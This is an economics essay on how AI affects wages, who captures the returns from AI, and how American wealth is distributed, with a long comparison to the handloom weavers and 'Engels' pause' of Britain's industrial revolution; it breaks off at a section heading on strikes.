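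The Centre's alternative explanation is weak productivity growth combined with a rising minimum wage (Smith, 2026, *The AI wage premium hit 62%*). A higher minimum wage raises pay in cleaning, catering and other jobs that language models can't do, so office workers' pay falls relative to pay in those jobs. In Britain, pay was squeezed most at the top of the pay range, whereas Edlich and Slok found the largest American losses at the bottom.

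British employers have not been cutting exposed jobs overall. Using data up to March 2026, Serôdio found in *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* that employment had grown between 1.7% and 6.1% faster since ChatGPT's release in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure than in one at the 10th. Highly exposed occupations were already growing faster before the release. Hours in exposed jobs also rose slightly.

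Other British research is more pessimistic. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) found that exposed jobs still paid more than others, but that this premium had shrunk by nearly 12% between 2017 and 2023–24. It treats the change as early evidence that AI is displacing workers. But most of that period came before ChatGPT, and comparing two dates can't show when the premium began to shrink.

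Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London studied job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. He found the largest falls in employment and wages at high-paying firms and in professional occupations, according to the university's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025). His data begin less than two years before ChatGPT's release, too late to show a trend that started in 2019.

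Evidence on vacancies is similarly mixed. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* estimates that vacancies in exposed occupations were about 5.5% lower in the second quarter of 2025 than the earlier relationship between exposure and hiring would predict. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain’s Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026), vacancies in exposed occupations were already falling before ChatGPT was released and have increased since the summer of 2024. Both findings could be right if vacancies have only partly recovered.

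An earlier trend could also distort the American results. If pay in exposed occupations had fallen by a steady 1.2% a year relative to other occupations from 2015 to 2025, average relative pay would be about 6.6% lower in 2023–2025 than in 2015–2022, even if AI had no effect. That is almost exactly Edlich and Slok's main result. Year-by-year estimates can reveal such a trend, and those of Azar and colleagues show no systematic one between 2018 and 2022, so an earlier trend doesn't easily explain their findings.

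### Danish workers who use AI and those who don't

An occupation can be exposed even if few people in it use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares people in Denmark who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after chatbots arrived. It links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of their earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers.

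Two years after ChatGPT's release, using AI had made no measurable difference to earnings, hourly wages or recorded hours, even for people who used chatbots every day or said they had become much more productive. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Most Danes in these occupations negotiate pay with their employer every year, so wages had time to respond. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), offered a partial explanation. Users saved only about 3% of their time, and little of that gain reached their wages.

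Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark, as it had in the United States. But the decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This counts against the simplest explanation of the Stanford results, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners.

The Danish comparison of users and non-users is less informative about the threat of automation, which could affect both groups. If AI had reduced the pay of every Danish accountant by 5%, the comparison would have missed it. Employers might also hire fewer beginners because they expect to adopt AI later. The Danish records stop in December 2024, while Azar and colleagues found that the gap in American starting pay kept widening until 2026.

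Some Danish AI users gained by changing occupation. Users were more likely than non-users to switch, often into IT support or office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other employed workers, but too few users switched to raise the average. Early users of new tools may also be more ambitious, and might have moved up anyway.

Firms that use AI may likewise have been doing better before they adopted it. Serôdio cites a study of about 12,000 European firms in which adopters paid higher wages on average. Serôdio also cites American research in which the firms that spent most on AI had expanded their workforces by about 10% relative to firms that had not yet adopted it.

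American workers who list AI skills on their profiles also have starting pay 8–9% higher than others in the same occupation, firm and city, according to Azar and colleagues. Smith reports a much larger premium of 62%, which the consultancy PwC calculated for jobs that ask for AI skills by name. Yet Azar and colleagues also found that starting pay fell where AI skills became more common, so a skill can raise the pay of the person who has it even as the going rate for the work declines.

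### Why the results differ

The studies define both exposure and pay in different ways.

| Study | What counts as exposure | Pay measured | Who is compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | Tasks that language models could do or speed up | Median hourly, advertised and starting pay | Occupations in the same industry or firm |
| Edlich and Slok | Tasks people have done with Claude | Average annual pay | Highly exposed and other occupations |
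| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Tasks that language models could do or speed up | Base pay | Fifths of occupations, by age group |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | A worker's use of chatbots, or an employer's encouragement | Earnings and hourly wages | Users and non-users in exposed occupations |

Measures of what AI could do often disagree with measures of what people do with it. Edlich and Slok report a correlation of 0.65 between the Claude data and the measure Azar and colleagues used, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The Claude data leave out work done with other companies' AI and tend to classify work as editing or programming, even when workers would describe it by its purpose. When Azar and colleagues switched to the Claude data, they still found lower pay in exposed jobs, though with less certainty.

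Average pay also depends on who is left in the job. Imagine an occupation with ten juniors who earn 50 and ten seniors who earn 100. The average is 75. If firms stop replacing juniors and only five remain, the average rises to 83. Even if everyone's pay then falls by 5%, the average is 79, still above 75. Reduced hiring of young people can therefore hide a pay cut. This could affect any study that relies on an occupation's average pay, and it is why the Stanford team looked separately at people who had stayed in their jobs.

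Inflation can't create a pay gap between occupations by itself, because researchers adjust everyone's pay for the same prices, but it can make a gap open faster. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, but when inflation is high they can cut real pay by giving small raises. Some of the relative decline since 2022 could come from employers using inflation to lower wages they already considered too high, whatever the reason.

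Interest rates are a more obvious rival explanation, since American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Firms that depend on borrowing might have cut back even without AI, and exposed workers could be concentrated in those firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI. When they controlled for this sensitivity, their 18-point employment gap barely changed. They measured sensitivity using rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected the production of goods, so they may understate the effect on office work. Azar and colleagues largely avoid the problem of differences between firms by comparing occupations within the same firm.

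Working from home is harder to separate from AI, because software developers, accountants and consultants are exposed to both. Beginners learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home, which makes them less attractive to hire. Serôdio describes research by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler on hiring in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires when considered separately. When the researchers considered them together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI was close to zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this with payroll data and found that AI still predicted a decline.

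The objection is weaker for pay. When Azar and colleagues accounted for remote work, their estimate for starting pay barely changed. The estimated loss in the government survey became somewhat smaller but was still significant.

### Weaker bargaining or weaker demand

Even if AI has lowered pay, it could have done so in several ways. Firms may need less of the work. They may need as much as before, but the threat of automation may let them pay less for it. Or AI may enable more people to do the work, making it less scarce. Pay falls in all three cases, but other outcomes should differ.

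| | Firms need less of the work | Employers can insist on lower pay | More people can do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies and hiring | Fall | Hold steady or rise | Rise |
| Employment | Falls, or holds steady if workers can't easily move elsewhere | Holds steady or rises | Rises |
| Hours per worker | Fall | Hold steady or rise | Little change |
| Moves to other employers | Fall | Fall if all employers offer less, rise if only one does | No clear change |
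| Value of a worker's extra output compared with pay | Little change | Rises | Little change |

The middle column assumes that worker and employer bargain. But an employer that sets the wage itself and faces few competitors for staff may choose to hire fewer people, because it would have to offer more to attract the last few and then raise everyone else's pay too.

The evidence on young Americans fits the first column best. Firms hire fewer of them into exposed jobs but pay the ones they hire about the same, as one would expect if demand had fallen and wages were slow to adjust. In Britain, pay has fallen while employment has grown and hours have lengthened slightly, which fits either of the other columns better. But that trend began in 2019, so AI can't have started it.

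Azar and colleagues' results are the hardest to classify. Pay and moves between employers fell while employment held steady, which fits either of the first two columns. The researchers say their estimates can't distinguish between the two, and that both can operate together, since lower demand for the work also means fewer rival offers. Data on hours would help, but the study has none.

The last row of the table is the most direct test. Azar and colleagues estimate the wage markdown, which is the gap between workers' pay and the value of their extra output. They can't observe that value, so they infer the markdown from how strongly departures respond to pay. If pay has little effect on whether workers leave, employers can pay them less. The results imply that workers in the most exposed fifth of the sample received about 91% of the value of their extra output before ChatGPT and 85% afterwards.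 For the least exposed fifth, the share fell from about 79% to 73%.

The loss is about six points in both groups. Taken at face value, this means employers gained about as much power over exposed workers as over less exposed ones, so that gain can't explain why pay fell further in exposed jobs. Weaker demand would have to account for most of that difference. However, the formula assumes that employers set wages on their own, and Azar and colleagues warn that it may fail where workers bargain over pay. They present the calculation only as an illustration.

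## Who will own the returns from AI?

If AI holds down pay in exposed jobs, someone else receives the money. It could go to the companies that develop AI models, to the owners of the chips and data centres that run them, or to the firms that use AI. Competition could push these companies to pass it on to customers through lower prices, and some workers may claim part of it. People whose pay falls may still gain as customers or shareholders.

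### How scarcity divides the gains

Suppose processing a batch of insurance claims used to cost 100 in wages, and competition kept the price to customers at 100. AI can now do the work for 10, the cost of its chips and electricity. The saving of 90 goes to whoever controls something the others need and can't get elsewhere. In each row of the table, at most one thing is scarce and competition is strong in everything else.

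| What is scarce | Price of computing | Price of the AI service | Price to customers | Who gets the 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | Customers |
| Chips and data centres | 100 | 100 | 100 | Their owners |
| Capable AI models | 10 | 100 | 100 | The developer |
| Insurers | 10 | 10 | 100 | The insurer |
| People who can run the system | 10 | 10 | 100 | Those workers |

No price can exceed 100, because people could still do the work the old way at that price. In practice several things are scarce at once, so their owners have to bargain over the 90, as a worker and an employer bargain over a surplus. The former claims handlers gain in the first row only as customers, and in the last row only if they are the ones who can run the system.

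### Why a few developers might dominate

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argue that AI development tends towards concentration. They made the case in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) and again in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), which Barr summarised in his July speech.

One reason is economies of scale. A model that costs $10 billion to train costs $100 per customer if it has 100 million customers, but $1,000 if it has 10 million. The same model can also translate, write code and answer legal questions, so a developer can spread the cost over many markets. More customers bring in more data and more money for computing, and both improve the next model.

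AI can also speed up research on AI. Suppose the leading company's model is 10% better than its rival's. If the leader's better tools let it improve by 50% a year while the rival manages 40%, the lead grows to 55% in five years. Barr thinks the advantage of the industry's leaders may prove unprecedented. He describes, but does not predict, a future in which companies outside the dominant few have worse access to AI, so they and their employees become more productive only slowly.

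High training costs don't guarantee high profits, however. If two companies have each spent $10 billion on equally good models, neither can undo that spending. Each still gains from any customer who pays more than the cost of running the model, so they may undercut each other until neither can recover what it spent on training. Customers benefit from the lower prices, at least until one company leaves the market.

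### Why AI might become a cheap commodity

Competition can also come from open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. Suppose the best proprietary model does work worth 100 to a user, an open-weight model does work worth 80, and each costs 10 to run. The open-weight model leaves the user 70 better off, so the proprietary developer can't charge more than 30, even if it has no other rival.

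This limit on what the leader can charge falls as the open-weight model gets closer to the best one. If Korinek and Vipra are right about AI-assisted research, the gap between the two models will widen and the leader will be able to charge more, but the gap will stay small if rivals can copy new methods quickly.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI makes it easier to start a business but also gives large firms economies of scale. Barr said in November that competition among AI companies had so far kept access relatively broad, according to IANS.

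The fact that there were few developers would not by itself prove that they had market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a market can become concentrated because efficient firms win customers. Whether a developer has market power also depends on how one defines the market. It might face dozens of rivals in summarising documents and only two in running a complicated software project.

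### What investors expect

Investors are betting that at least one stage of AI will not become a commodity. The Economist's *How to share AI riches* (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's latest funding round had valued the company at nearly $1 trillion. If its profits never grew, a company would have to earn about $50 billion a year to give investors a 5% annual return at that valuation. A developer would struggle to earn that much if competition kept its prices near cost, unless the market became enormous.

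The same article put Jensen Huang's stake of nearly 4% in the chipmaker Nvidia at $175 billion, which implies that the company was worth more than $4.4 trillion. Investors valued Nvidia at over four times as much as Anthropic. This fits the second row of the table, where developers compete and the owners of scarce hardware collect the gains. But share prices reflect expectations, and investors could be wrong about how long chips will stay scarce.

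Hardware suppliers already benefit from AI spending, because they keep the money from America's surge in imports of AI computers even if developers never make a profit.

A developer's losses are harder to interpret. Suppose it earns 10 from customers, spends 6 on serving them and spends 8 on training its next model. It loses 4 overall but makes 4 on its existing business. A price war would reduce what it makes on existing business, whereas spending more on training would not. Lower prices don't necessarily mean lower profit margins. If the price of a task falls from 20 to 5 while its cost falls from 10 to 1, customers pay much less, but the developer now charges five times its cost instead of twice.

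### Who owns American wealth

If the owners of capital collect most of the gains, the result depends on who they are. The Federal Reserve interviews American families about their finances every three years, and its 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances covered 4,367 of them. EconoTimes reported the main figures from Barr's November speech. The groups in the table overlap.

| Group | Share of household wealth |
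|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | One-sixth |
| Richest 1% | About a third |
| Richest tenth | Nearly three-quarters |
| Bottom half | About 2% |

The 40% of households between the middle and the richest tenth own the remaining quarter or so. A household needed $16.3 million to enter the top 1%. The median household had about $215,000 and the average was $1,241,500, according to International Business Times' *Key Takeaways From The Fed's 2025 Survey Of Consumer Finances* (2026).

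Other Federal Reserve data give somewhat different figures. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports that this share is the highest since records began in 1989 and that the bottom half holds 2.3%. In the July speech, Barr put the top tenth's share at only 59%, using accounts that also count promised pensions. The bottom half owns very little by any of these measures.

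The survey does not show that AI has widened the gap. The central bank described wealth inequality as "little changed" since 2022. Bureaucracy Times' *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (2026) objects that median wealth fell from $3,800 to $1,700 in the poorest quarter, while it rose 31%, to almost $3.7 million, among the tenth with the highest incomes. Both descriptions can be right, because the poorest quarter owned so little that losing half of it hardly affects anyone's share.

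The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that incomes became slightly more equal. After inflation, median family income rose by 7% and the average fell by 6%. Bureaucracy Times notes that this may be partly because the 2022 survey asked about income in 2021, when Americans made unusually large profits from selling shares and other assets.

### Why pensions and index funds spread only part of the gains

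Most American families own shares, but the amounts are very unequal. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) reports that 56% of families own shares, counting investment funds and retirement accounts. Among the 19% who own individual shares, the median holding is $30,000 and the average is $524,300. Households between the median and the richest 10% own 17% of publicly traded shares. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the top 10% own 88% of the shares that households hold outside retirement accounts. The richest 1% own more than half of all stock wealth, according to *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (International Business Times, 2026).

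Suppose a family earns $80,000 a year from work and has $50,000 in an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a list. If the fund earns 4%, the family gets $2,000 a year. If AI doubled companies' profits and the family got $4,000 instead, a 2.5% pay cut would wipe out the gain. A 4.9% cut, the size of the relative loss that Azar and colleagues found in exposed jobs, would cost the family almost twice the gain. A family with the same pay and $1 million in the fund would still be about $36,000 a year better off after the same 4.9% cut.

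A traditional pension that pays a fixed monthly sum spreads the gains even less. When the shares in the pension fund rise, the employer can contribute less, but the retired worker receives the same amount.

Ordinary funds also buy few shares in private companies, which may be growing fastest. The share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcaster. They attribute the rise mainly to technology that outsiders find hard to value, which makes small investors willing to pay less for it than large investors who can investigate. Anthropic did not go public until November 2026, months after private investors had valued it at nearly $1 trillion. Until a company goes public, small investors can benefit from its growth only indirectly, for example through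 a listed company that owns part of it, as Microsoft does with OpenAI.

Housing, the main asset of many less wealthy families, is a poor substitute for shares. It makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but Trammell and Patel doubt that automation will make a cheap house much more valuable, since a house in Kansas City, for example, does not help produce chips, robots or energy.

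### How wealth could compound

Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would keep growing if machines could do all the work. They start from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labour needed each other. Extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, each extra machine earned less and workers became more valuable. This kept inequality from growing indefinitely. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital had not been an easy substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

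If robots need no workers, adding more of them does not make each one less useful, so returns to capital would not fall as capital accumulated. Wages would no longer catch up with income from capital, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Restrepo's model shows that this could happen even if everyone still had a job.

Suppose two families live entirely on their investments. One starts with 1,000, earns 8% a year and saves three-quarters of that return, so its wealth grows by 6% a year. The other starts with 100, earns 5% and saves two-fifths of the return, so its wealth grows by 2%.

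| Year | Richer family | Poorer family | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 30 | 5,743 | 181 | 32 |
| 60 | 32,988 | 328 | 101 |

The poorer family's wealth more than triples, so it becomes poorer only relative to the richer family. If both families earned 8%, the ratio would still reach 50 after 60 years because of the difference in saving.

Wages normally let the poorer family catch up. If it could also save 10 a year from its pay, its wealth would grow by 12% in the first year, twice as fast as the richer family's. After 60 years the ratio would be about 22 instead of 101. A family whose wages are too low to save anything can't catch up this way, even if it keeps its job.

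Inequality would rise sharply even before any compounding. Economists often measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for listed shares. If all income came from capital, income would be at least as unequal as wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

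Inheritance would also matter more, since children who couldn't earn much from work would depend on what their parents passed on. Heirs have often squandered family fortunes, which has kept those fortunes from growing indefinitely. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from squandering the money.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, examines the essay's claims that labour's share will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He finds that the essay conflates several separate questions, such as how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax.

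Depreciation could take a large share of what robots earn for their owners. If a robot earns 30% of its price each year but loses 25% of its value, the owner's net return is only 5%. Trammell and Patel expect equipment to become obsolete faster as technology advances. Even if the number of robots grows fast, their owners might therefore have less to reinvest than it seems.

The argument depends even more on full automation. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share could rise if some essential work still required people. They also concede that AI might help small savers pool their money and value private companies, which would narrow the gap in returns but not the gap in saving.

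### Workers who have claimed a share

Some workers already share in the returns from AI. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Team Now Worth More Than Bottom Third of All US Households* (2026) reports that when Anthropic went public, an investment firm's chief executive said the company's team was worth more than the bottom third of American households. The comparison is less remarkable than it sounds, because about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The team's total can also hide large differences between its founders and its newest recruits.

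AI researchers can insist on shares because few people have their skills and rival companies want to hire them. Paying in shares also suits a young company that is short of cash. An employee who receives 0.001% of a company worth $10 billion has a stake worth $100,000. If the company grows to $1 trillion without issuing more shares, the stake will be worth $10 million. If the company fails, the stake will be worth nothing, which is a risk that ordinary wages don't carry.

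Factory workers can get a share of the returns from AI through collective bargaining. In September 2025, the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix agreed with its unions to put 10% of operating profit into staff bonuses and to remove the cap on them. AI companies were buying its most advanced chips as fast as it could make them, so a strike would have been very expensive. Unlike a fixed raise, this bonus grows with the company's profits, but workers get no bonus when there is no profit.

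Building workers on data-centre projects are paid more because skilled tradespeople are scarce and the AI industry urgently needs them. A claims handler whose employer buys AI has no such advantage, because the AI makes the handler easier to replace.

Even the advantage of AI companies' own staff may be temporary. Trammell and Patel point out that founders and early employees create new fortunes, which keeps the holders of old fortunes from eventually owning everything. If AI could do the work of founders and researchers, the rewards for starting a successful company would go to whoever already owned the machines.

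## Britain's industrial revolution: decades of weak wages, then recovery

In the early nineteenth century, successful mill owners made fortunes from Britain's cotton industry while most of its workers grew poorer. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), there was no mass unemployment. Between 1806 and 1820, the number of people working in cotton rose by a third, to 366,000, but their average weekly pay fell by almost half, from about 200 pence to 108 (a pound was then worth 240 pence). Across the economy, real wages grew slowly until about 1840 and then rose for the rest of the century.

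### The handloom weavers

Cotton has to be spun into yarn and then woven into cloth, and machines took over spinning first. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 2,000 hours with the best machine of 1780 but 300 by about 1795. People still had to weave the cheap yarn by hand, so weavers became scarce. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) estimates that their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 95,000 in 1792. Their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, according to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020).

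The table shows what happened next. The statistician George Wood compiled the employment and pay figures in 1910, and the power-weaving figures come from Allen.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Cotton factory workers | Weaver's weekly pay (pence) | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 90,000 | 240 | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 126,000 | 99 | 10% |
| 1830–32 | 240,000 | 187,000 | 75 | 55% |
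| 1850 | 40,000 | 331,000 | – | 97% |

Between 1806 and 1820, weavers' pay fell by 59% while their number grew by 56,000. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings could buy 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–25, based on an average of flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers also worked longer, reportedly going from four days a week in the good years to six days of 14 to 16 hours by the 1830s.

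Acemoglu and Johnson link this collapse to the power loom, but most of it came too early to be explained by direct competition from machines, which wove only a tenth of cotton cloth in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to take up, so the high pay of the 1790s had attracted thousands of newcomers, who probably brought pay down. Merchants may also have used the prospect of power looms to cut what they paid per piece, as in the bargaining model where the employer could automate, though neither study tests this. After 1820, power looms reduced weavers' pay and then, from the 1830s, their employment.

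Weavers had few alternatives to working at home. Factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, many of them women and children, whom owners could pay less. No other industry near the weavers' homes in Lancashire was growing fast enough to absorb them. Factory work paid about 124 pence a week in 1820, a quarter more than weaving at home, but some weavers refused it because they valued their independence.

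Allen argues that the weavers' prosperity ended because their high earnings made the power loom worth using. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, passed the shuttle across the cloth 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. It could compete only because handwoven cloth had become so expensive. Allen calculates that, with another machine to prepare the yarn, the loom broke even at 33 passes a minute. If weavers had earned as little relative to building labourers as they did around 1770, it would have needed about 70 passes a minute to break even, a speed looms did not reach until about 1820. This is an early example of Acemoglu and Restrepo's point that firms have most to gain from automating work that pays a premium.

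Ireland offers a rough check. In Ulster, where wages were low, people still wove linen by hand in the 1840s. Manufacturers turned to power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made workers scarcer and more expensive.

Work was less plentiful for women. By 1770, spinning wool at home employed most of the women in the country, and Allen thinks that spinning machines created large-scale technological unemployment for the first time. Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* also treats the period as a case of technological unemployment, although many economists doubt that technology has ever caused large and lasting job losses. Figures for the cotton industry alone leave out most of these women.

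### Engels' pause

Weavers were an extreme case, but workers in general also fell behind. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen found that output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker grew by 90% and real wages by 123%. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845, as the pause was ending.

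Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. A spinner who could tend twice as many spindles produced no more until someone paid for the extra spindles and a mill to put them in. Firms could rarely make up for missing equipment by hiring more people, and Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at only about 0.2. Technology began to advance faster after 1800, but there wasn't enough equipment for workers to make full use of it. The return on capital rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth, while wages stagnated.

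These profits eventually ended the shortage. Workers on average saved nothing, so the money for investment came from the owners of businesses and land. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6% of their income and landowners 13.8%. With his figures for each group's share of national income, these rates imply that total saving rose from 7.6% of output in 1800 to 9.3% in 1840. Once capital had caught up with technology, further advances raised wages as well as output.

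Allen fitted the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it also reproduced the timing of the change between those years. When he removed population growth from the simulation, the pause disappeared, because the economy had fewer new workers to equip. Crafts and Mills, who modelled England's population and economy from 1570 to 1850, also attribute most of the weakness of real wages to a surge in population. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising quickly, so population growth alone can't explain the pause.

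### The dispute over prices

Historians largely agree about how much money workers earned but disagree about what it could buy. Crafts gives four estimates of real wage growth between 1780 and 1840.

| Estimate | Growth in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

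In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein (1998) concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, after adjusting for unemployment, family size and the costs of city life.

Clark's more optimistic estimate depends heavily on the price he used for bread, the largest item in a worker's budget. He suspected that the quality of bread had declined, so he inferred its price from the price of wheat instead of using shop prices. Allen replied in *Pessimism preserved* (2007) that the law defined a standard loaf, whose price is on record. His own index combines what he considers the best parts of Feinstein's and Clark's, and is much closer to Feinstein's. Even Clark's figures show a period of stagnation, though a milder one.

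Most wage series record pay per day, so historians have to guess how many days people worked, which is another source of error. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) avoids this guess by using payments to workers hired by the year, and finds that the older method underestimates incomes during the industrial revolution.

Crafts accepts the lower estimates of wages but disputes the rest of Allen's account. He calculates that output per worker grew by 39% between 1780 and 1840, not 46%. More importantly, he finds that labour's share of income rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen's figures show it falling from 56% to 44%.

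The difference comes from which prices they use. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker grew by 44%, but wages could buy only 27% more of what workers consumed. Measured against the prices of what Britain produced, however, wages grew by 40%, almost as much as output per worker. Cotton cloth had become much cheaper, but workers spent most of their money on food. Their living standards could therefore lag behind output while their share of national income stayed roughly the same. The same distinction complicates the American figures for 2026.

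If Crafts is right, the new industrialists gained mainly at the expense of landowners. Between 1770 and 1860, the share of income going to capital rose from 17% to 31%, and the share going to land fell from 22% to 8.5%. That weakens Allen's mechanism, because landowners also saved. By his estimates, moving 10% of national income from workers to capitalists would raise saving by about 2% of national income, but moving it from landowners would raise it by only 0.6%.

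Crafts thinks there was not much growth to share before 1830, because most of the economy still used old methods and steam engines contributed almost nothing to productivity. His account is consistent with the collapse of weavers' pay, because new technology can ruin a large trade without reducing labour's share of the whole economy's income.

### Machinery and workers' power

Acemoglu and Johnson combine the ideas of two writers. One is David Ricardo, the economist behind comparative advantage. He told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the weavers' distress influenced him. As they explain his revised view, a machine that replaces workers raises average output per worker but can reduce how much one more worker would add to output,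 and so lower the wage.

The historian E. P. Thompson emphasised how the work itself changed. Weavers at home had chosen their own hours and worked alongside their families, whereas in the factories owners set the pace and the length of the day. Living conditions in the growing cities were dreadful, and in parts of Manchester 7,095 people shared 33 toilets.

Workers had little power to resist. The law banned them from joining together to demand higher pay, but employers in the same area could agree not to hire anyone who had quit a rival firm. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832. In August 1819, perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' pay, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. The authorities broke up the meeting by force, an event now known as the Peterloo Massacre.

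Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that workers gain from technology only if it creates enough demand for them and they have enough power to claim a share. Their evidence on power is stronger for working conditions, which owners could choose, than for pay. Factory workers' real wages hardly rose between 1820 and 1850. Their inability to bargain could explain this, but so could a plentiful supply of women and children with few other job options. Competition also passed much of the gain to customers through cheaper cloth. Cotton goods made up 42% of British exports by 1814–16, so many of those customers lived abroad.

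### What ended the pause

Several things changed in the workers' favour during the nineteenth century, and they didn't all depend on anyone needing their work.

| Possible cause | Timing | Did it depend on a need for workers? |
|---|---|---|
| More capital | Investment reached 11% of output in the 1830s | Yes, because capital was of little use without labour |
| New tasks and industries | Railways from the 1830s, more widely after 1850 | Yes |
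| Unions | Ban lifted in 1824, secure legal status in 1871 | Yes, because strikes have to hurt the employer |
| Wider suffrage | Many working men gained the vote in 1867 and 1884 | Disputed |
| Factory law | Major acts in 1833 and 1847 | Not directly |
| Cheaper food | Grain tariffs repealed in 1846, American grain from the 1870s | No |

Capital and new work are the most likely to have started the recovery, because they came at the right time. Their effects are hard to separate, since the railways were both a huge investment and a new source of jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson credit new work in design, repair, maintenance and offices, but some of it appeared while wages were still weak. The number of lower-middle-class families, a rough guide to the growth of such jobs, rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, according to Crafts. New work may have raised pay generally only after some time,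 or once there was more capital.

Cheaper food does not seem to have been the main cause of the rise in real wages in the 1840s. In Crafts's figures, wages rose by 17% that decade relative to workers' cost of living, and by 18% relative to the prices of what Britain produced. If cheaper food had been the main cause, the first figure should have been clearly larger, because food took up more of workers' budgets than of national output. American grain later lowered food prices further, but Allen's model reproduces most of the later rise in wages without it. Cheaper food raises living standards whether or not employers need workers, as long as employers don't cut pay in response.

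Emigration also raised wages, though Allen considers it secondary. Workers who could sail to America or Australia had a better outside option, and each departure slightly reduced the supply of labour in Britain. Both effects depended on employers abroad needing workers, even if British employers did not.

Unions and wider voting rights came too late to explain why wages began to rise. They may help explain why pay then grew faster than output per worker: between 1860 and 1900, pay rose 1.6% a year and output per worker 1.0%. Acemoglu and Johnson believe both were essential, but don't separate their effect from that of new technology. Allen's model produces a rising labour share in those decades without including unions or voting rights.

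Factory law improved conditions more directly than pay. An 1833 act barred children under nine from most textile mills, and an 1847 act limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day. Most workers still couldn't vote, so Parliament didn't pass these laws to win their support at elections. Acemoglu and Johnson note that factory owners were in more direct conflict with workers than the aristocracy was, and landowners could restrict factory hours without losing much themselves. Workers therefore gained some protection partly because the people who controlled the state had different interests from the factory owners.

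## What would make the erosion hard to reverse

British workers eventually recovered what they had lost, largely because employers still needed them. A loss caused by AI could last longer if strikes stopped hurting employers, unions declined, people stopped learning skilled work, governments ran short of tax revenue, or the owners of AI shaped the law. Each would do lasting harm only under certain conditions.

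### When a strike stops hurting the employer

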